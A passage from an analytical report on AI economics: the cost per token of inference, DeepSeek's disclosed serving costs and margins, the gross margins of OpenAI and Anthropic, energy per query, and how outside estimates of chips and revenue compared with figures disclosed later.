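Erdil's full model includes the delays in passing data between chips, and assumes that chips sustain 70% of their rated arithmetic speed and 75% of their rated memory speed. In one result, seven H100s run Meta's Llama 3 70B for 136 users at a time, at 107 tokens per second for each user. The chips cost $14 an hour and produce about 52 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $0.27.

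That is about seven times the lowest cost in the table, and much of the extra money buys speed. Seven chips can each load part of the model at the same time, but they have to exchange results several times in every layer, and they do little useful work while they wait.

A provider can choose from many combinations of speed and cost, so the model needs an assumption about how much customers value speed. Erdil found that the results matched real providers' prices and speeds if doubling the speed made a token about eight times as valuable to customers. The $0.27 result is based on a factor of 16. Assuming that customers care less about speed would give a lower cost on the same hardware.

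Utilization, the share of a chip's rated arithmetic speed achieved in useful work, also differs between prefill and decoding. Erdil calculated about 17% for decoding with a 16-bit version of Llama 3 70B and expected at least 50% for prefill. Input tokens should therefore cost about a third as much as output tokens, which was close to the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

Several other properties of a model or its software can change the cost considerably:

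- **Long conversations.** A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and loads them again for each new one. For Mistral Large 2, a French model, this means loading 36 gigabytes per output token in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the loading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens. Batching doesn't help, because each user has a different conversation.
- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. But different requests use different parts, so a large batch may need nearly all of them, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. If each token uses one in 32 of the "experts", a batch of 10 uses about 27% of them on average and a batch of 100 uses 96%. Such a model needs many more users to reach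 its lowest cost.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability, a four-token draft yields about three tokens per pass by Erdil's formula. In Erdil's model this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, at a cost per token about 12% higher.
- **Better software.** DeepSeek's fourth-generation model ran poorly on AMD's chips when it came out in 2026. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made it run more than 100 times as fast, according to SemiAnalysis.

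Outsiders can look up the size and structure of an open model. For GPT-4, Erdil had to rely on an unofficial description to estimate a cost of $4.53 per million tokens. Any error in that description would directly affect the estimate.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

On March 1, 2025, DeepSeek published figures for the computers that served its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial English version, gives an average of 226.75 servers. Each had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

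226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

The models wrote 168 billion tokens that day, so the cost was about $0.52 per million output tokens. This charges the whole cost to the output, although the models also read 608 billion input tokens. DeepSeek gave the average speed of its servers in each stage, which makes it possible to divide the cost:

| Stage | Tokens | Tokens per second per server | Server-hours | Cost | Cost per million tokens |
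|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill (input) | 608 billion | 73,700 | 2,292 | $36,700 | $0.06 |
| Decoding (output) | 168 billion | 14,800 | 3,153 | $50,500 | $0.30 |

The server-hours add up to 5,445, almost exactly the 5,442 implied by the average of 226.75 servers. DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same totals, so the match shows only that the figures are consistent with each other.

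The input looks especially cheap because 56% of it was text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. If reusing that text cost nothing, each million tokens of new input cost about $0.14, nearly half the cost of a million tokens of output.

Other engineers came close to these results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s that produced 22,300 output tokens per second per server, at a cost of $0.20 per million tokens. That cost matches a rent of $2 per chip-hour and covers only decoding, so it should be compared with DeepSeek's $0.30, not $0.52. A test with a steady load and prompts of equal length should also be cheaper than a public service, where demand changes by the hour.

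Erdil's model gives a cost of $1.10 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3 when each user receives 116 tokens per second. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. Each of its servers was therefore generating about 700 answers at once, or nearly 90 per chip, compared with fewer than five per chip in Erdil's result. Much of the difference in cost comes from that choice of speed, so a cost per token is hard to interpret without the speed of the service.

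DeepSeek also kept its costs down by using fewer servers for inference at night and giving the others to research and training. At its busiest it used 278 servers for inference. Renting that many all day would have cost 23% more.

DeepSeek assumed the $2 rent, and every result in the table is proportional to it. At the $4.50 per H100-equivalent that Google agreed to pay SpaceX from October 2026, the $0.52 result would rise to about $1.17.

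### The theoretical 545% margin

DeepSeek compared its cost with the revenue it would have received if it had charged R1's prices for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists those prices, which give this calculation:

| Tokens | Quantity | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
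| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total for theoretical revenue was $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of about $475,000, which is 545% of the cost. Companies usually report gross margin, which is profit divided by revenue and can't exceed 100%. DeepSeek's theoretical gross margin was 85%.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. People used its website and app for free, and customers paid much less for V3 than for R1 and got discounts at night. DeepSeek would have covered its chip rent by collecting 15.5% of the theoretical revenue, but the published figures don't show whether it did. The calculation also leaves out the cost of staff, research and training.

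### How fast prices have fallen

A token's cost sets a rough floor for its price, but the gap between the two depends on competition. Erdil found that companies running Meta's open models charged less than twice their estimated chip rent. R1's output price was more than four times DeepSeek's cost, even including the cost of reading prompts.

Epoch AI measured how the price of a fixed level of performance changed up to early 2025. For each of six benchmarks, it tracked the price of the cheapest models that could match a well-known model's score. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

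These rates come from fitted trends, which can differ a good deal from actual price changes. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4, which beat its score on the science questions, cost $0.12 in December 2024. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year.

The steepest trends cover short periods. Epoch AI's fitted price for matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions fell from $11.09 to $0.21 between May and December 2024. If the price kept falling at that rate, the 53-fold drop over seven months would become roughly 900-fold over a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines may not last, and a forecaster shouldn't extend this one to a second year.

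A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer, because models that reason at length write far more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance. It found that this cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for the leading models, and attributed the fall to market forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

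The number of tokens needed for the same result can fall too. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 27% in April 2025 using 43 million tokens, and GPT-5.2 reached the same score that December with 5 million. Even if each of the newer model's tokens cost three times as much, the total cost would fall by nearly two-thirds.

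Du (2026) tracked prices by class of model rather than for a fixed level of ability. Token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, but recent trends differ by class. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Prices of the most expensive models showed no clear trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

| Source | Price measured | Yearly fall |
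|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model with a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Du | A token from a cheap model | 1.9-fold |
| Du | A token from a mid-range model | 1.6-fold |
| Du | A token from a top model | No clear trend |

These findings are compatible because the price of a given capability falls quickly, but many customers keep buying the newest and best model, whose price hardly falls. The first two rows are more useful for forecasting when a small business could afford a certain capability. Du's classes, together with a developer's mix of models, are a better guide to that developer's revenue per token.

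### GPT-5's margins

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have suggested that each model earns enough to pay for its own development, and that their companies lose money only because they are already developing the next one. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests this for GPT-5. OpenAI's revenue and costs are public only for the whole company, so the paper includes those of all OpenAI's products from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to GPT-5.2's on December 11.

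Revenue in those four months was about $6.1 billion. To estimate inference costs, Sevilla and colleagues started from a reported gross margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion of its $13.1 billion in revenue on inference. They assumed that this spending rose and fell with revenue:

$8.8 billion × ($6.1 billion ÷ $13.1 billion) ≈ $4.1 billion

Other computing equipment added $0.2 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. After a further $1.2 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration, OpenAI roughly broke even before counting research and payments to Microsoft.

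Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, more than twice the roughly $2 billion of gross profit that followed. They call this calculation illustrative because it is unclear which research belongs to which model. Earlier work also went into GPT-5, and some of the $5 billion will benefit later models.

The 30% margin comes mostly from the reported 33%, so it is not independent evidence. If that report was wrong, the estimate is wrong by a similar amount. Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026 after receiving new information, so even this relatively well-documented case was hard for outsiders to estimate accurately.

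The margin also depends on whether an analyst counts the cost of serving free users. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025. Counting only that cost against the year's revenue gives a margin of 66%, which better describes what OpenAI earns from a paying customer. The 33% margin is more useful for judging whether paying customers cover the cost of serving everyone else.

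This distinction affects a comparison by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had predicted that margins on OpenAI's developer interface would stay above 50% through 2025. FutureSearch later found that they did across all models but not for the newest ones, and cited Epoch AI's figure of about 30%. But that figure covers the whole company and includes the cost of free ChatGPT users, who don't use the developer interface, so it can't show that the prediction failed for the newest models.

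### Anthropic's margins in 2026

Anthropic's filings provide better evidence for 2026. Epoch AI had used a reported gross margin of 40% to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, and Sacra calculates that revenue was 2.08 times this expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Combining these figures with quarterly revenue gives:

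| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 28% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% |

As Sacra cautions, the last column is not a gross margin, because the expense includes computing that did not serve customers. Excluding that computing would raise the percentages, while including other costs of sales would lower them.

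Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Cloud partners keep just under 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Subtracting this from the 52% also gives a gross margin of 44%, assuming every chip was serving customers. Some chips were surely training models or running experiments, so PitchBook's estimate is probably too low unless Anthropic had other large costs of sales.

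The fall from 52% to 42% came mainly from expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

### Energy per query

Electricity use follows from the same chip time as cost:

energy per query = power of a chip and its share of the server × seconds of chip time

For example, a 500-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 working at 10% of its rated 16-bit speed takes one second to perform them. The H100 and its share of the rest of the server draw at most about 1,450 watts, and perhaps 1,000 on average. At that average, the answer uses about 0.28 watt-hours (Wh).

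Early estimates put the energy use of a ChatGPT query at about 3 Wh. One common estimate multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for a web search by ten, because Alphabet's chairman had said in 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as a search. His remark was about money, not energy, and the search figure was 14 years old.

Epoch AI later estimated 0.3 Wh for an average query to GPT-4o. Altman then gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, and Google reported a median of 0.24 Wh for Gemini. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) treats Altman's figure as corroboration and Google's as similar. The three figures are close, but they measure different things:

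| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Wh | Early outside estimates | A ChatGPT query, inferred from the cost of a web search |
| 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI's calculation | An average text query to GPT-4o |
| 0.34 Wh | OpenAI's statement | An "average query" to ChatGPT, with no published method |
| 0.24 Wh | Google's measurement | The median text prompt in the Gemini app, including idle machines and cooling |

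Only Google's figure is based on a published measurement. Google also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh for the same prompts, which counts only the energy the AI chips use while they are working. The choice of what to include changed the result more than twofold. None of the figures includes the energy used to train the model.

Google's figure is a median, so half of all prompts use more, and some may use far more. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and one long task uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh but the average is 0.68 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss most of the electricity used in this example.

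At OpenAI's stated 0.34 Wh per message, ordinary messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans would use only 2–6% of the company's total capacity in 2025. People on these plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June, which would need an average of 37 megawatts, while OpenAI's capacity grew from 600 to 1,900 megawatts during the year. Research, software customers, images, video and idle capacity must account for most of the rest, unless the average message uses much more energy than OpenAI stated.

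### Reasoning and agents

DeepSeek's disclosure can help estimate the energy used by longer tasks. If its H800 servers drew as much power as H100 servers, the 1,814 chips used up to 63 megawatt-hours that day, not counting cooling. That is about 0.38 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, including the energy for reading the prompts. A 500-token answer would use 0.19 Wh, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use 3.8 Wh. The old figure of 3 Wh is about right for an answer with long reasoning, though it was too high for a typical chat message in 2025.

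Agents take in much more text than they produce, so their energy use depends heavily on whether the provider stores text that the model has already processed. At the same power and the speeds DeepSeek reported, 1,000 output tokens take about 0.22 Wh and 1,000 new input tokens about 0.10 Wh.

Take the earlier example of a 20-step agent that reads 210,000 tokens, of which 20,000 are new. Suppose it also writes 10,000 tokens:

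| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text costs nothing | 2.0 Wh | 2.2 Wh | About 4 Wh |
| The model processes all text again | 21 Wh | 2.2 Wh | About 23 Wh |

This small task would use between 17 and 97 times as much energy as Google's median prompt. The estimates are for a model the size of DeepSeek's running on chips from 2023. A larger model would use more energy per token, while newer chips would use less. For a service that mainly runs agents, energy per million tokens, measured separately for input and output, is more useful than energy per query.

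### Training computation

Analysts estimate the computation used to train a model from its size or from the hardware. The size formula is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and adjusting the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware method, which Dean used, implies that 16,000 H100s running at 35% of their rated 16-bit speed would take about 74 days to do the same work. If both sets of inputs are available, analysts can check one estimate against the other. Both methods normally cover only the final training run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run took less computation than GPT-4.5's, but that its total was probably higher once experiments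 are included.

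## How estimates compared with figures disclosed later

Outsiders can check an estimate only if someone later discloses the same quantity, and that has happened in only a few cases. Some of these cases test a method of calculation, such as converting Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips. Others test only whether a journalist's source passed on the right number from a company's books. The errors below are percentages of the later figure, and a minus sign means the estimate was too low.

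### Nvidia's chips through October 2025

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China by October. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately. Epoch AI counts packages, so the equivalent figure is 3 million. Anyone who compared Huang's 6 million directly with Epoch AI's estimate would have wrongly concluded that the estimate was less than half the true number.

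Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8% more than Huang's figures imply, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% fewer. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% too low. The error in total computing power is larger because each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100s. The model gives 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.6 million that Huang's figures imply.

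Rounding could explain the Hopper error, since "4 million" may mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million. It can't explain the Blackwell error, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million pieces of silicon, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded to 6 million.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper chips and too little to Blackwell. At its central prices, the 300,000 extra Hopper chips account for nearly $9 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwell chips, or almost half of the 460,000 missing from its estimate. An average Blackwell price of about $36,000 instead of $39,000 would explain the rest. Epoch AI considers this lower price possible because it priced every chip as part of Nvidia's most expensive type of system, and some customers bought cheaper versions.

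The Hopper result is not an independent test, because Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement, and a higher price gives fewer chips. Huang also said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, which is close to the prices the press had reported for those years. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, 25% more than Huang stated. An analyst who relied on the reported prices and did not know Huang's total would probably have overestimated the number of chips by about that much.

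The Blackwell result is more informative because Epoch AI describes no such adjustment to Blackwell prices. It left the difference unresolved because it judged the totals to be not far off and wanted a model that would also work for later chips.

### A coding error that the total did not reveal

Epoch AI found a mistake in its Nvidia model while rewriting the code in January 2026, according to its changelog. The program had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, and so had counted too few chips. Correcting the mistake raised the estimate of Hopper sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back almost to where it had been.

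The faulty program had therefore given nearly the same Hopper total as the corrected one does now. Comparing that total with Huang's could not have exposed the error, because the wrong prices happened to produce a plausible answer. The new price assumptions are reasonable, since they fall within the range of press reports. But once an estimator adjusts a model to fit a disclosed figure, that figure can no longer test the model. If Epoch AI had not published the adjustment in its changelog, the close match would look like a success for the method.

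The same update changed the estimates for Google's TPUs, though Google had disclosed nothing new. After experts commented on the model, Epoch AI assumed that Google had switched to newer chips sooner. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%. Google has still not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revision made the estimate more accurate.

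### Amazon's Trainium2 chips

Amazon's chips provide a cleaner test because Epoch AI published its estimate of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips before Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, while most of the 90% intervals in the chip sales data extend only a factor of about 1.5 from the central estimate.

The extra 1.1 million chips equal about 720,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's whole estimate for SpaceXAI. They are still less than 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the mistake matters much more for a study of Amazon or Anthropic than for a world total.

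In March 2026, Epoch AI replaced its estimate with the figure Amazon disclosed, so the current dataset no longer shows how far off the estimate was. To check the accuracy of a dataset's earlier estimates, researchers need its old versions or a record of the changes.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2025

Before Anthropic's public filing, the press reported that its 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion and that it had spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Reuters then saw a draft of the prospectus. *Exclusive-Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which imply revenue of $4.59 billion, so the earlier figure of $4.5 billion was 2% too low.

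That gap is a small error, probably from rounding or from figures that were not yet final. Differing definitions can't explain it. Revenue without the cloud partners' share would have been only about $4.2 billion, so the leaked $4.5 billion must have been gross, like the figure in the accounts.

The draft also narrows down Anthropic's 2024 revenue, which outside estimates had put between $200 million and $1 billion. Revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so it was about $380 million in 2024. The highest estimate was more than 2.5 times that amount. That estimate may have been an annualized figure for the end of the year, since annualized revenue had reached $875 million by January 2025.

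The comparison of computing costs is less direct. The draft gives $7.33 billion for "compute and infrastructure" in 2025, so the press figure was 7% lower. That $7.33 billion was three times the 2024 cost, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, close to the leaked $2.5 billion. But "three times" may be rounded, so the 2024 cost could have been anywhere from $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

The full-year figure fits the accounts that Anthropic later published. According to Sacra, compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting that from the full-year figure leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter, which is between the $2.05 billion for the third quarter and the about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

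Most of the 7% gap is probably due to different definitions. "Compute and infrastructure" is broader than "cloud computing" and may include equipment or services that Anthropic doesn't rent from a cloud company. The press figure for the first quarter of 2026, about $3 billion, was also lower than the one in the accounts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the cloud partners' share of sales under sales and marketing, so that share doesn't cause the gap. However, a figure leaked before the books closed could also be too low, and the press accounts of the draft don't list what "compute and infrastructure" covers.

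Epoch AI put a 90% interval of about 20% in either direction around each leaked spending figure, and both of the later figures fall well inside those intervals.

The accounts also raise the estimate of Anthropic's computing power. The leaked annual totals implied about 720,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The filed quarterly figures imply spending at a rate of about $12.6 billion a year, or about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the same rental price. That is just inside Epoch AI's interval of 840,000 to 1.72 million, but it is too high if the infrastructure item includes much besides chips. The filing therefore reduces the disagreement between the two approaches but doesn't show which is right.

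### Leaks about 2026

Leaks of quarterly revenue were also accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a collection of press reports, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the filings imply $4.73 billion. The leaked figure for the third quarter was within 1%.

Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter was less accurate than these leaks. The company reportedly expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue was $11.56 billion and operating profit was $974 million, so the forecasts were too low by 6% and 43% respectively. Profit was small compared with revenue and costs, so a modest error in forecasting either could cause a large percentage error in profit.

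The leaked profit margin for the third quarter was further off than the leaked revenue. Mowshowitz cites a leaked adjusted operating margin of 11%, while Sacra gives 15% from the filing. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash donations. The leaked figure was more likely preliminary or mistaken than the result of excluding only one of these costs, since excluding only the donations gives about 8% and excluding only the stock-based pay gives about 3%.

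Leaked and filed figures differ most on future computing costs. The draft gave at least $518 billion over a decade for six partners, while the $895.4 billion in the November filing covers more contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used the October draft to describe a bill of up to $750 billion, including up to $150 billion for deals still being negotiated. Comparing a single contract avoids most of the difference in coverage. Anthropic's commitment to Google rose 3%, from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $114.5 billion in the October filing.

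### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI has not published accounts, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified it. Cape Fear Advisors treats the figures as reported rather than filed. Revenue was $13.07 billion, almost exactly the $13.1 billion CNBC's sources had given.

Outsiders could have used OpenAI's annualized revenue to calculate a figure of $12.1 billion, which would have been 7% too low. This calculation is a better test of what outsiders can do by themselves than CNBC's figure is, because CNBC's sources probably took their number from the same books that the auditors examined.

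### SpaceX's filings

SpaceX, which owns the laboratory SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has published accounts since it listed on the stock market in June 2026. These accounts don't allow a similar test of estimates for the laboratory's computing power or revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory used 640,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceX gives no figure for that date but reports a "nameplate compute capacity" of 1.0 gigawatts on March 31, 2026. Its registration statement gives about the same figure for its two Colossus sites near Memphis.

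A rough comparison is possible for March. Epoch AI's chip counts for the two sites, including the newest group of 110,000 chips, which started running by April, imply about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power and 1.0 to 1.1 gigawatts of facility power. The estimate is about right if SpaceX meant facility power, but almost 20% too low if it meant IT power. Without the newest chips, even facility power would be only 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts, so SpaceX had probably installed most of them by the end of March.

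Even a disclosure for the right date wouldn't independently test Epoch AI's estimates, because many of its chip counts come from SpaceX's own statements. Epoch AI also uses SpaceX's accounts to set an upper limit on its estimate of how much computing power the laboratory rents. For example, SpaceX's AI business spent $1.176 billion on research and development in 2024, and the laboratory's cloud bill was probably smaller.

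Revenue estimates are harder to check because SpaceX's accounts combine the laboratory with X, the social network. Since May 2026 SpaceX has also rented computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Parekh reports that the AI business produced SpaceX's first profit as a public company, in results published in October 2026. SpaceX probably counts Anthropic's rent as part of that business, so the profit may come more from renting out computers than from selling access to its own models.

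### The errors side by side

The table includes the estimate of energy per ChatGPT query, which OpenAI's chief executive later followed with a figure of his own.

| Quantity | Estimate or leak | 90% interval | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculated by outsiders** | | | | |
| Nvidia Hopper chips, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | Typically a factor of 1.5 either way | 4 million | +8%, after adjusting prices |
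| Nvidia Blackwell chips, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | Typically a factor of 1.5 either way | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million | Typically a factor of 1.5 either way | 1.4 million | +79% |
| Energy per ChatGPT query | 0.3 Wh | – | 0.34 Wh | −12% |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $12.1 billion | – | $13.07 billion | −7% |
| SpaceXAI's computing power, end of 2025 | 640,000 H100-equivalents | 590,000–790,000 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
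| **Leaked to the press** | | | | |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | – | $4.59 billion | −2% |
| Anthropic's computing cost, 2024 | $2.5 billion | $2.1–3.0 billion | About $2.4 billion | Within rounding |
| Anthropic's computing cost, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $5.7–8.2 billion | $7.33 billion | −7%, probably definition |
| Anthropic's revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | – | $4.73 billion | +1% |
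| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | – | $16.96 billion | −1% |
| Anthropic's adjusted margin, third quarter of 2026 | 11% | – | 15% | −4 percentage points |

The later figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's figures come from accounts for which it is legally liable, while Huang gave round numbers. OpenAI did not publish how it calculated its energy figure, so the 12% error could be due to a different definition of a query.

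### What so few cases can show

The leaked revenue figures were all within 2% of the accounts. This is good evidence that the press had reliable sources at Anthropic, but it shows little about how well outsiders can calculate a number that nobody has leaked. All six leaks in the table also concern one company. Another company's insiders might be less accurate or leak only flattering figures.

The two intervals that can be checked, those for Anthropic's computing costs, both contained the later figure. This is weak evidence that such intervals are wide enough. If an estimator's 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time, there would still be a 25% chance that both of two intervals contained it. Even ten independent cases would not be conclusive, because an estimator whose intervals contained the truth 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine right.

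The figures that companies disclose also tend to be easier to estimate. Accountants have to add up revenue and spending, securities law requires listed companies to publish the totals, and journalists can often learn them beforehand. No law requires Google to publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company, or Anthropic to publish how many tokens it processes. Epoch AI's intervals are also much wider for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory than for SpaceXAI.

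The number of Trainium2 chips was an exception because it was hard to estimate but Amazon still disclosed it. Epoch AI's estimate of that number has the largest error in the table. Epoch AI took the number of chips at known sites and divided it by the share of all Trainium2 chips that it assumed those sites held. It used a similar method to estimate Anthropic's sales through cloud partners, and that estimate was probably also wrong by a large factor.

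The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory also depend on assumed shares, and there are no disclosed figures to check them against. Their errors could easily be closer to the 79% for Trainium2 than to the 8% for Hopper.

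## How uncertainty should be reported

Companies never disclose most of the quantities that outsiders estimate, so readers have to rely on the estimator's own account of the possible error. Estimators usually express this error as a confidence rating in words, an interval, or an upper or lower bound.

### Grades, intervals and bounds

Verbal grades such as "Confident" or "Likely" can mean different things in different datasets. You and colleagues grade company figures by the quality of the source, so a "Likely" revenue figure could be off by 2% or by half. In June 2024 Epoch AI redefined the grades in its models database using 90% intervals, so a grade there describes how large the error could be.

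People can test a set of 90% intervals by checking whether about nine in ten contain the true value. Bounds are the lowest and highest values possible under stated assumptions, and they don't show which values in between are more likely.

The table applies all three to Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic was using 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024.

| Form | Example | What a reader learns | What a reader doesn't learn |
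|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal grade | "Likely", for the press report of Anthropic's 2024 cloud spending | Credible journalists had an inside source | How far off the number could be |
| 90% interval | 145,000–298,000 | The probable size of the error | Which inputs are guesses, and whether the definition is right |
| Bound | 114,000–381,000, if Anthropic spent at a rate of $2.5–5 billion a year and paid $1.50–2.50 per chip-hour | Every value the assumptions allow | Which values are most likely |

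A bound can be correct even if the central estimate is badly wrong. Epoch AI counted about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at two sites, so a lower bound of one million would have been correct, but its central estimate was almost twice the number Amazon later disclosed.

### Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024

Epoch AI started from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a constant percentage rate, the annual rate of spending on December 31, 2024 was about $4 billion. Other growth curves give between $2.5 billion and $5 billion. Epoch AI thought growth more likely came late in 2025, which implies lower spending at the start of that year. Its central estimate of the annual rate on December 31, 2024 was $3.58 billion, with a 90% interval of $2.73 to $4.47 billion.

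The other input is the price. One-year rents for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, because it had longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's central value was $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, with an interval of $1.51 to $2.52. The estimate is then:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

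Both inputs have lognormal ranges, which extend above and below the middle by the same factor rather than by the same amount. The price of $1.95 could be wrong by a factor of about 1.29 in either direction, which gives a range of $1.51 ($1.95 ÷ 1.29) to $2.52 ($1.95 × 1.29). The factor for spending is about 1.28.

Lognormal ranges suit quantities that can't be negative. If an estimate of 100 chips could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the lognormal range is 33 to 300. A range of plus or minus 200 would also end at 300, but it would start at −100 chips.

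To combine the two errors, an analyst takes the logarithm of each factor, squares both, adds them and takes the square root:

ln(combined factor) = √(ln(1.28)² + ln(1.29)²) ≈ 0.355

The combined factor is about 1.43, which gives a range of about 146,000 to 298,000. This nearly matches the range of 145,000 to 298,000 from Epoch AI's simulation, so a reader can check the published interval with a calculator.

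The combined factor is smaller than 1.65 (1.28 × 1.29) because independent errors are unlikely to be both large and in the same direction. If the two errors were always in the same direction, the 90% range would be about 126,000 to 345,000. With independent errors, that wider range would have about a 98% chance of containing the true value.

### Errors that move together

Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 1 if they always rise and fall together to −1 if one always rises when the other falls. This calculation divides spending by price, so errors in the same direction partly cancel.

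| Correlation between the errors in spending and price | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 207,000–211,000 |
| 0.5 | 163,000–269,000 |
| 0 | 146,000–298,000 |
| −0.5 | 135,000–323,000 |
| −1 | 126,000–345,000 |

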